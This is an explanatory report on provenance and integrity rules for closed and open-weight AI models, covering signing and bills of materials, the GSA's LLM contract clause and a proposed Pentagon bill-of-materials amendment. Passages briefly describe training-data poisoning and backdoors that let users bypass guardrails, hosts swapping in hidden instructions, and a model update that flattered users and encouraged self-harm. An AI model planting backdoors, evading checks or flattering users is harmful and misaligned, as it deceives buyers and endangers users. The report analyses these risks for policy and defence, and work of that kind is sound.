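# Provenance and integrity requirements for closed and open-weight AI models

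## What provenance and integrity mean for an AI model

Provenance and integrity requirements are rules in contracts, laws and technical standards that require an AI model's supplier to show where the model came from and that nobody has secretly altered it. Provenance is the record of who made a model, what they made it from and how. Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorised or secret changes to the model, its data or the software that runs it. Both ideas come from software security, which pairs integrity with confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping the system running).

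*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity is neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Companies work to prevent outages because they lose money immediately, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft. No equivalent framework exists for tampering. Meanwhile, governments have become heavy users of AI. In a survey the paper cites, 64% of US federal employees use it daily or several times a week.

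Older software rules also fit models badly, because a model learns its behaviour from data rather than from instructions that a programmer writes and a reviewer can read line by line. Someone who slips bad examples into the training data may leave no visible mark on the finished model.

### From training data to a running service

A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes. A developer produces the weights by running a training program that adjusts them a little at each step as it processes a very large collection of text and other material, often trillions of tokens (word fragments). Further training on smaller, chosen datasets then shapes how the model behaves. Continuing to train a finished model for a new purpose is usually called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

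Somebody must then load the weights onto machines and run them. A hosting provider does this and sells access. Its customers send in text and get text back without holding the file. The host may first quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. An outsider can interfere at any of these stages, and different companies often run them.

### Three ways to release a model

Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a closed model, meaning that users reach it through a hosted service and the weights stay private. A closed model can have several hosts. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as the company's own platform. Different product names can also refer to the same weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable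 and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A buyer who wants to identify a model must therefore decide whether to identify only the weights or also the filters around them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. Moonshot first offered it through its own applications, then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) says it has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Anyone with enough hardware can now run it. Writing about its predecessor, Kimi K3, in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) noted that a weights release lets other organisations host and modify a model themselves. The download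 page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the weight files, a model card describing the model, a licence specific to it and custom code. The loading commands on that page turn on the "trust_remote_code" setting, so anyone who follows them also runs Moonshot's code, which an integrity check of the weights alone would miss.

People often call open-weight models open source, but most models with that label come without their datasets or training process, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. A fully open model includes both. On 30 November 2026 the non-profit institute Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small language models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release contains the weights, training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. Ai2's *Who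 gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched the training data of an earlier model, Olmo 3, and showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. They could not have done this with the weights alone. However, the largest Olmicro model has about a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a buyer who insists on the fullest record may have to accept a much weaker model.

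Legal definitions of openness, in US procurement and in the EU AI Act, need not follow these lines.

Release type also determines what a developer can do once something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

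### Six claims that a requirement may demand

"Prove the provenance and integrity of your model" can mean at least six things:

1. The named publisher released this model.
2. The file is exactly the one that the publisher released.
3. The model derives from the earlier models that the supplier names.
4. The developer trained it on the data, and by the steps, that the supplier describes.
5. The model carries no planted behaviour.
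6. The service that sells access to the model really runs it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, which is the main reason to keep them apart.

Downloaders have practical reasons to doubt who published a model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which attackers on Hugging Face chose account names that looked like those of reputable organisations. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, which a stranger could have used to upload files under somebody else's name. In the impersonation cases, the file may well be intact, but it does not come from the organisation the downloader has in mind.

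A model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it was built from, needs its own evidence because legitimate modification changes a model's files. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The two have different weights, so comparing their files would show only that they differ. A note from the distributor could identify the parent model, but only if the distributor is honest. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes both problems and proposes comparing patterns within the weights, which requires access to them. Developers can also embed a watermark, a deliberate identifying mark, before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can circumvent tools of this kind, but that the tools are informative in many cases.

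Training history is harder still to establish, even for an honest developer. A complete record, as Banerjee and Aarne describe it, might include the weights before and after every training step, the data used in that step, the random seeds and several other quantities. Keeping all of this would create major storage bottlenecks. An auditor cannot simply repeat the training and compare results, because two runs of the same recipe generally do not produce identical weights. Buyers mostly receive a model card, and Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one.

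Planted behaviour includes backdoors, which stay dormant until a trigger appears in the input. A developer can sincerely but wrongly deny that its model has one. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then, by their account, get past the model's safety guardrails. The model really did come from DeepSeek, and nobody had altered the finished file. A backdoor can take very little malicious text. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

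The claim about the service applies only when someone else runs the model. A host could load different weights, or keep the right weights and add hidden instructions that change the answers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking the running model against a reference value, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. If a model file held only the letter b, SHA-256, a standard hash function, would turn it into 64 characters that begin 3e23e816. Replacing the b with c would change one bit of the file, from 01100010 to 01100011, and the new hash would begin 2e7d2c03.

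A hash alone does not help much if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash next to it. A digital signature closes that gap by tying the hash to the holder of a private key. The steps are these:

- The publisher computes the hash of the file b and combines it with the private key to produce a signature.
- The publisher releases the file, the signature and a matching public key. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them.
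- A customer downloads the file, computes its hash afresh and checks the signature against that hash and the public key. If the file still holds b, the check passes.
- Suppose one bit changed on the way and the file now holds c. The customer's hash begins 2e7d2c03, the signature matches only the hash that begins 3e23e816, and the check fails.

The attacker could sign the altered file with a different key, so the customer also needs to know who owns the key. A trusted authority can vouch for this by issuing a certificate that ties the key to a named identity. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a scheme with certificates that typically last ten minutes and a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A publisher that monitors the log can spot signatures it didn't make. The industry now has a common specification for signing models in this general way.

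A model's size is not a major obstacle to signing it. The software splits large files into pieces, hashes each piece and then hashes the list of hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in about 32 minutes on a powerful server. Hashing took nearly all of that time.

An attestation is a signed statement by a person, organisation or device about how something was made or what is running. A company that fine-tunes the toy model might sign "we made c from b, with this dataset". A processor might sign a report that it has loaded a program with a certain hash. One model can need many attestations. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists separate ones from dataset providers, makers of base models, fine-tuners and operators, and every fine-tune or quantisation requires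 a new hash and signature.

A bill of materials records this information in a machine-readable list of components, with their suppliers, versions and hashes. For the toy model, it would name b as the parent of c, give both hashes and identify the dataset. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites the machine-learning version of CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials standard also numbered ECMA-424, as an existing format. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the list could include a cryptographic commitment to the training data, a short value that fixes the dataset without disclosing it. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the dataset while keeping the rest private. That would be useful in a copyright dispute, for instance, but someone would still have to establish that the training run used exactly the committed dataset.

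If the check on b passes, the customer knows that whoever controls the publisher's key signed exactly this file. If the key is safe and the customer has the right one, that settles the claims about the publisher and the unaltered file, but leaves the other four claims open. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature on its own gives "no information about what a model actually does or how it was produced". An employee could have poisoned the training data before the signing, and the signature would still be valid. An attestation or a bill of materials may cover lineage and training, but the cryptography proves only who made the statement, and that person may be mistaken or lying. A customer who uses a hosted service may also have verified a file that the host never loads.

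### Who can check what

Six kinds of people or organizations might do the checking. The table shows what each can ordinarily see. "Outputs" means the model's answers to whatever the checker sends it.

| Checker | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, code, logs and its own service | Weights, training data, code and logs, but not the copies that others run | The published material and any unpublished logs, but not the copies that others run |
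| Hosting provider | Its own machines, and as much of the model as its agreement with the developer allows | Weights, its own software and machines, but not the training data | Weights, training data, code, and its own software and machines |
| Customer | Outputs, the developer's documents and contract terms | Weights after a download; through a host, also outputs and the host's contract terms | Weights, training data and code after a download; through a host, also outputs and the host's contract terms |
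| Independent auditor | Outputs, and whatever else the developer grants | Weights; training data only if the developer grants it; a host's machines only if the host does | Weights, training data, code and checkpoints; a host's machines only if the host grants it |
| Regulator | Published documents and outputs, and whatever the law lets it demand from the developer | Weights, and whatever the law lets it demand from developers and hosts within its reach | All published material, and whatever the law lets it demand from hosts within its reach |
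| Public | Published documents, and outputs where the service is open to all | Weights, model card and licence | Weights, training data, code and checkpoints |

The auditor's access to a closed model is the entry that varies most, since the developer sets it case by case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The card is more than 70 pages long, but its section on the model's data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7.

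The bottom row changes a lot from left to right, but it never includes a host's machines. Publishing the weights, or even the training data, doesn't let the public see the computer that produces a given answer. A customer who rents Kimi K3.1 Pro from a host can inspect the published file and still not know whether the host is running it.

### Why the same wording places unequal burdens

Suppose a ministry's AI contracts all require the supplier to document the origin of the model and its training data, and to certify that the model is free of unauthorised changes. Two companies bid. One developed a closed model and hosts it. The other is a small firm that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, fine-tuned it and runs it on rented servers.

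The developer of a closed model has nearly all the evidence that exists, but it has commercial and security reasons not to disclose it. Training data is commercially sensitive, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker who understands a developer's data filters can write poisoned text that gets past them. This security concern is legitimate, but it only justifies keeping the filters from the public. An auditor or regulator bound to secrecy could still inspect them. If the ministry accepts a certificate without supporting evidence, it is taking the developer's word, because as a user of the service it can see only outputs and documents.

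The small firm is in almost the opposite position. It can hash every file, search the weights for oddities and give the ministry a copy, all without anyone's permission. But it cannot describe the training data, because it never had that data. It may have no contract with Moonshot beyond the licence that came with the download, and so no right to an answer about the data. A large customer might get an answer anyway, but a small one probably will not, and the maker may be in another country. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. If the firm had started from somebody else's fine-tuned version, it would have to ask both Moonshot and whoever did the fine-tuning.

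Wording the requirement differently would change who bears the greater burden. A duty to hand over the model for inspection would be easy for the small firm to meet, but it would require the closed developer to hand over its most valuable asset. If the duty were to withdraw a faulty model everywhere, the closed developer and its hosts could comply. The small firm could switch off its own servers, but neither it nor Moonshot could reach the other copies.

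The firm's own fine-tuning further complicates its certificate. The weights it delivers no longer match any hash that Moonshot published, so a check against the original release will fail even though every change was authorised. Because the firm is the developer for the fine-tuning step, it holds the data, code and logs and can document that step as fully as the ministry wants. It can pass on only what Moonshot chose to publish about the model's earlier development.

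## The US government's contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government buy through. Since 19 October 2026, its contracting officers have had to use clause 552.239-7001 when they buy a large language model (LLM) that will handle government data. Most of the clause covers that data, including who may see it and when the supplier must delete it. GSA also asks where the model came from, whether a foreign company controls it, how the supplier tests it and what the supplier has changed.

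### Two drafts and a class deviation

GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies order commercial products. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have put the clause into every contract for AI capabilities, and Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) predicted new disclosure duties for contractors and service providers. The draft flatly banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. This would include open-source model components from abroad. Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro in Virginia would not have exempted a bidder from the ban, because a Chinese company developed the parent model.

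After industry objected, GSA moved the clause to a later update of the Schedule and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA published the second draft on 17 June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. It covered only LLMs. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft replaced the foreign ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" American AI, with an exception for incidental foreign components. The draft relied heavily on flowdown terms, which the prime contractor (the company that signs with the government) must impose on its suppliers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes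 Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would apply to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no part in the prime contract.

In late September GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The memo behind it is RGO-2026-01, by GSA's senior procurement executive. Contracting officers may use deviation language immediately, must use it from the listed date, and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to Koses (2026) in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or, after another round of public comment, writes it into the regulations. On 13 October, Wiley (2026) reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*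 that GSA intended to include the clause in Refresh 34 of the Schedule, scheduled for 6 November. New GSA solicitations must include the clause whether or not that refresh happened on schedule.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
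| Foreign models | Banned, components included | Contractors must "maximize the use of" American AI | Origin and control terms, with a flowdown exception for some open models and components |
| Suppliers reached | Contractors and service providers | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

### Objections to the June draft

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, argued that the flowdown terms would apply to the wrong company. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's point that the publisher of an open model might never receive or process any government data. Such a publisher could not fulfil the terms, so its models would drop out of federal contracting. PSC (2026), a contractors' association,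 likewise called the flowdown obligations "unworkable" for open-weight developers. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), or ACT, asked GSA to exclude open-weight developers that do not host their models. It also asked for a risk-based standard for material changes and foreign components.

Palantir, whose software platform runs other companies' models, told GSA that holding a platform provider to standards for models it does not control rested on "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it believes the agency has no independent authority to make a government-wide one. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected more mildly that the draft was written as if contractors own and operate their models, when most integrate or use somebody else's.

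Nvidia and Palantir each had a reasonable complaint, but if GSA fully accepted both, it would have nobody to ask about a model's training. The publisher would have no obligations because it never sees the data, and the platform would have none because it did not train the model.

The final clause is closer to Nvidia's position than to Palantir's. GSA deleted its definitions of the four supply-chain roles and added a definition of "Subcontractor" that covers only firms that both supply the contract and process, transmit or handle government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, compares this change with a line from Nvidia's comment: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The change also largely resolves ACT's and PSC's complaint about flowdown, because a developer that only posts weights for download handles no government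 data.

Palantir got less, because the prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause. The contractor now has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required due diligence over the model's developers, operators, integrators and service providers. GSA did not withdraw the clause. On the question of authority, Koses's memo applies the deviation to GSA's own contracting activities, which is formally narrower than a government-wide rule. But the effect reaches well beyond GSA because other agencies order through its contracts.

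ACT's request about foreign components also had a mixed result, with an exception for open-source components but not for models that publish only their weights. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw "many improvements" but still found several areas that could keep technology companies out of the public sector.

### Three definitions of open

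GSA added three definitions to the final text that matter for model origin. In substance, as Wiley gives them, they are:

- **Fully Open Model:** an LLM whose architecture and parameters anyone can inspect, together with its code (for training, validation, inference and data processing) and its datasets (for training, validation and testing).
- **Open-Weight Model:** an LLM with public parameters, but without public training code and data to go with them.
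- **Open-LLM Component:** a component that is free and open source software, comes as source code, and has a licence allowing anyone to use, study, modify and redistribute it. GSA ties this to the treatment of open source in NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls.

The definition of a Fully Open Model depends on what the public can inspect and does not mention a licence, whereas an Open-LLM Component is defined by its licence and source code. Custom loading code supplied with a model might therefore count as an Open-LLM Component if its licence is open enough, but the model's weights would not. If a developer publishes a model's weights and training code but withholds the data, the model is not a Fully Open Model, and it does not quite fit the wording for an Open-Weight Model either.

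Contractors need not flow down terms on "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control" for a Fully Open Model or an Open-LLM Component. Open-weight models get no such exception, as Will notes. The definitions suggest why. A buyer who distrusts a foreign developer can read the source code and, for a Fully Open Model, also search the training data. A buyer with only the weights has a very large set of numbers and few other facts besides the developer's name and country, and so uses the country as a substitute for the missing evidence.

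A test of foreign control is a weak substitute for inspecting a model's training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an American open-weight model and would have little trouble passing such a test, but a buyer has no more access to its training data than to Kimi's. A foreign group could release a Fully Open Model with a few hundred poisoned documents in its dataset. Others could inspect the public data, but the model would qualify for the exception whether or not anyone had paid for a search.

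The definition of "Subcontractor" also makes the exception narrower than it first appears. If a contractor downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on its own machines, Moonshot has supplied a public file and handles no government data. Under the final wording, Moonshot is therefore not a subcontractor, and the contractor has nobody to pass the terms to. If the contractor instead rents the model from a hosting provider, the host does handle government data, so the contractor must pass the origin terms down to it for Kimi but not for Ai2's fully open Olmicro. The exception applies only to flowdown and is not a general clearance for foreign models. GSA has separate supply-chain rules, and its *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) lists foreign ownership, control or influence among the risks that can lead the agency to remove a product or terminate a contract.

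### Documents, trade secrets and notices of change

GSA can't simply demand a certificate of origin from every bidder. The regulation attached to Koses's memo "must not require a certification from an offeror or contractor" unless a federal statute allows it. Under the final clause, a contractor instead demonstrates compliance through the flowdown terms in its subcontracts, attestations from subcontractors, and a record of its due diligence. These are all statements by people, which may be good evidence of who promised what but do not identify a file the way a hash does.

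Under the clause, contractors must still give GSA documentation and testing methods on request, in connection with the "unbiased AI principles" that a 2025 executive order requires agencies to apply when they buy models. The June draft had added an exemption from the documentation requirements for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

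A trade-secret exemption helps only the closed developer, because a firm that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training records to protect. A GSA officer who asks both for the sources of their models' training data may get an answer from neither, since the developer can claim trade secrecy and the host can say it does not know.

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less accurate or truthful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, and that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative impacts found.

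Suppose a developer adjusts a model's filters on 2 November. On 9 November, the developer finds through testing that the adjustment has made the model give false answers more often. The notice is due by 16 November, two weeks after the adjustment. If the developer had not run the tests, the seven-day notice period might never have started.

For integrity, the larger weakness is that the duty applies only when the model's behaviour changes. If the contractor's tests do not contain a backdoor's trigger, scores stay the same and this term does not require a notice. A duty to report every change in the hash of the production weights would catch it, as long as somebody outside the attacker's control computed the hash. That duty would also produce many reports of harmless changes from developers that update their models often. Zava's list of notice contents does not include a hash.

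Other paragraphs let the government do some checks itself. It may run automated benchmarks on the live system, in the configuration its staff use, and the contractor must use best efforts to supply the tools. Testing the deployed system matters because a contractor could otherwise provide a separate copy that behaves better. For agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must also provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, including decisions about which model to route a request to. An agency could use that summary to check whether the expected model appears in the contractor's logs. However, the duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, and the contractor writes the logs. The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems.

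When a supplier replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A contractor that resells another company's model can't promise this, so if the other company controls the retirement, the contractor must only pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Under the clause, a reseller would have had until 7 October to warn its agency. A firm that hosts open weights is better off because it has its own copy, which the publisher cannot retire.

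One data-protection term could destroy evidence about a model. When a contract closes, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including "fine-tuned model weights", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion is sensible because weights trained on government data may reveal some of it. But if an agency later suspects that someone tampered with its fine-tuned model, the weights it needs to examine will be gone. An agency concerned about this should ask before closeout to keep a copy of the weights, or at least a hash and the training records.

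### Applying the clause to three bids

Suppose an agency wants an assistant to summarise letters from the public, and three companies bid.

The first bidder developed its own closed model and signs the contract as prime contractor, so the company that trained the model answers directly to the government. It has to vet the firms below it that handle the letters, such as a cloud company, and pass the clause down to those that deploy, operate or monitor the model. It can supply the best evidence of the three bidders, including training logs, data sources, internal test results and a history of changes. How much the agency sees depends on what it requests and how far the developer can invoke trade secrets. The agency can test the running service, but it can't check the weights unless the developer agrees to more than the clause appears to demand.

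The second bidder runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers. It signs the contract, but Moonshot, the model's developer, does not. The clause requires due diligence in selecting and overseeing subcontractors, so the bidder must vet its server company. Moonshot is not a subcontractor if it only published the weights, but a prudent bidder would still look into it, because the origin terms have no open-weight exception and the government could object later. The bidder can give the agency a copy of the weights, their hashes, the address it downloaded them from and a complete record of its own fine-tuning. For Moonshot's training data, it has only what Moonshot has published. Using gpt-oss-120b instead would make questions about foreign control much easier to answer, but it would not give the bidder better evidence about training.

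The third bid offers Olmicro, the fully open model from Ai2. The bidder that hosts it signs the contract, and Ai2 again has no duties under the clause unless it handles the agency's data. But here the bidder can use the published data, code and intermediate checkpoints to investigate the model's history without Ai2's help. The agency could hire someone to repeat that work. If the bidder uses a separate host, it need not pass down the terms on foreign control. The bidder could still alter its running copy as easily as the second bidder could, and the published training data would not reveal the change. The agency may also find that a small model writes poor summaries.

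The first bidder has the staff, records and contractual position to answer every question, so it would probably do best if the agency scored only the paperwork under the clause. The third would win easily if the agency instead scored what an outsider could verify about the model's history.

### Does following the data secure provenance?

Nvidia's principle works well for the clause's main purpose. Government letters can leak from the machines that process them, but not from a publisher that never receives them. It would make little sense to impose deletion and breach duties on Moonshot just because someone had downloaded its model.

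Most of the events that determine a model's provenance happen before any government data exists. The developer's staff choose and filter the training documents, decide which earlier model to start from, and run the training. A rule that applies to whoever handles government data reaches the host but not the developer, and the host may know nothing about these steps.

The principle can still support some of the six claims from the previous section. A host that handles government data can check the publisher's signature, if there is one, and confirm that it downloaded the right file. It is also the right party to hold accountable for whether the service runs that file. But it usually has to rely on the publisher's documents for the model's lineage and training history. It can test for planted behaviour, but the tests may miss it.

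Following the data often leads to the developer of a closed model too, but only because the same company trains the model and runs the service. If a cloud company ran a closed model on its own machines under licence, and the developer never saw customers' prompts, the developer might fall outside the clause under the final definition, just as Moonshot does. Much would depend on whether the developer had access for support or monitoring. The gap can therefore also affect closed models, although it is easier to see with open-weight ones.

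A better rule would separate data-handling duties from provenance duties. Terms on secrecy, deletion and breach reporting could still apply to whoever handles the data. For provenance, GSA could require whoever signs the contract to identify the exact model, check its signature where one exists, record its parent model and state which facts about its training are unavailable. An open-weight host could do this without a contract with the publisher. This would not supply the missing training record, but the agency would know what was missing before it chose a model. US defence procurement law takes a step in this direction with its bills of materials for AI.

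### Commercial terms and publishers that never sign

AI suppliers normally sell on their own standard terms, which customers accept by clicking a button or using the website. Under the final clause, GSA's terms override any conflicting contractor policies, terms of service, click-wrap or browse-wrap agreements, or other commercial agreements. The March draft also resolved conflicts in the government's favor, and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes an order-of-precedence provision in the June draft.

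The clause requires a closed developer that signs the contract to report certain model changes, even if its standard terms let it make them without telling customers. The company has agreed to the clause and is paid to comply. A subcontractor that accepts the flowdown terms is in a similar position with respect to the prime contractor.

An open-weight publisher has made no such agreement, and as a general rule of contract law, two parties cannot impose duties on a third by agreement between themselves. The regulation's definition of commercial supplier agreements covers terms that vendors customarily offer to the public, in any format, so it might include a licence shown on a download page. Even so, giving the clause precedence over the licence determines only what the government and its contractor owe each other and does not change the contractor's separate agreement with the publisher.

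A model's licence may forbid a use that an agency orders, and may disclaim all warranties when the agency wants documents about the training data. If the clause does require what the agency wants, the contractor can't answer the agency by pointing to the licence. It also can't make the publisher permit the use or send the documents. Its realistic options are to negotiate with the publisher, choose another model or decline the work. A contractor should therefore read an open-weight licence before it bids, even though the clause claims precedence over conflicting terms.

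### A security review for closed models only

While GSA was considering the comments on its June draft, the White House took a different approach to open models. According to a New York Times report that Will cites, officials said in August 2026 that the federal government would review only closed models for potential security risks, though this could change as the technology advances. The Information then reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework. Outsiders have had trouble checking the scope of the reviews since August, so the August statement may be out of date.

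Taken at face value, it fits poorly with the GSA clause. An American closed model would face a federal security review and then GSA's contract terms. A Chinese open-weight model would skip the review, but a contractor that offered it to an agency would face questions about foreign control. The GSA clause applies only to what the government buys, so if a private hospital or bank downloads the Chinese model, neither the review nor the clause covers it.

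One practical reason to review closed models first is that the government can't examine their weights without the developer's help, whereas any agency can download and test a published open-weight model without permission. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, argued in a July letter that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe" because they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

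But the argument is much weaker for a review before release. Until its developer publishes the weights, an open-weight model is as hidden from the government as a closed one. Early review is more valuable for open-weight models, at least the most capable ones, because nobody can recall the copies after release.

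## Bills of materials for AI in defence procurement

Representative Janelle Bynum of Oregon drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) in June 2026. The proposal would bar the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI until the contractor had filed an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" covering the models, data, software and hardware behind the system. The contractor would have to describe the model even if somebody else built it, whereas GSA's duties fall on whoever handles government data.

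### A proposal, not a law

Bynum offered the amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House probably never voted on the amendment. The House Rules Committee limited floor debate to amendments on a printed list, which is mostly alphabetical by sponsor and has no entry for Bynum between Burlison of Missouri and Calvert of California.

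The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text on 8 December. Negotiators can add a provision to a compromise even if it missed a floor vote. But the compromise was still a bill on that date, so Bynum's list remained a proposal.

House members had tried something similar a year earlier. Friedman (2025), in *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill*, reported that the House's fiscal 2026 bill would require a software bill of materials for AI. Biometric Update's *Congress charts diverging paths on AI in FY 2026 defense bills* described the mandate as covering every AI system the military uses. Neither of the final act's two general sections on AI security, 1512 and 1513, contains that mandate.

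Milder measures have had more success. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, in July 2026 the House adopted an amendment for voluntary guidance to help the Pentagon's AI contractors guard against spies and disloyal staff. The House also adopted a 72-hour deadline for certain critical contractors to report any hardware, software or firmware on their networks linked to Chinese companies. A separate Senate bill, covered that October in Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), combines reporting requirements for large AI contractors with additional voluntary guidance.

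### What the contractor would have to list

For each model, the amendment requires a name, identifiers, a version, a supplier, an origin, a lineage, a licence, an "integrity reference" and any registry the model came from. If the system includes agents, the contractor must also describe what they can read, write and execute. A fine-tuned model and its foundation model need separate entries.

The amendment leaves most of these terms undefined. An integrity reference is presumably a hash, since the text elsewhere gives cryptographic hashes as an example of a unique identifier. "Origin" is harder to interpret. The dataset fields include both "data origin" and "country of origin", which suggests that origin means something other than a country. If so, a contractor would have to give the country of origin for each dataset but not for the model itself. That would be odd given the Pentagon's concern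 about Chinese AI, and a definition could easily prevent it.

Each dataset has its own twelve fields, including ones where the contractor must state its name, version, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, supplier, creator, licence, origin and processing history. This requirement covers both training data and data the system consults while running.

These fields would provide evidence, or at least statements, about the publisher, the exact file, the lineage and the training data. No field covers planted behaviour, although a record of the training data could help someone look for it. The contractor must list the versions and configurations in production, but this list is the contractor's own account of what it runs.

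The contractor must also maintain the list so that it can deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. If researchers discovered on a Monday that someone had poisoned a public code repository, the Pentagon could request lists from all its AI contractors that day and have them by Wednesday. But if a list described the training data only as "public code collected in 2025", staff wouldn't know whether the model had been trained on that repository. Such a vague entry would arguably fail the amendment's requirement for enough detail to allow a "timely assessment" of such problems.

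The 48-hour period starts only when the Pentagon asks, so a contractor that swaps one model for another has no duty under this provision to volunteer the fact. GSA's seven-day notice requires the contractor to report changes without being asked, but only those that make behaviour worse in certain ways. A buyer would benefit from having both requirements.

The amendment also has a very wide scope: "goods or services that utilize artificial intelligence" could include a catering contract if the caterer forecasts demand with a machine-learning program. GSA, by contrast, limited its clause to products in which a language model is a material feature. The amendment has no waiver for facts a contractor cannot obtain.

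### Filling in the list for two models

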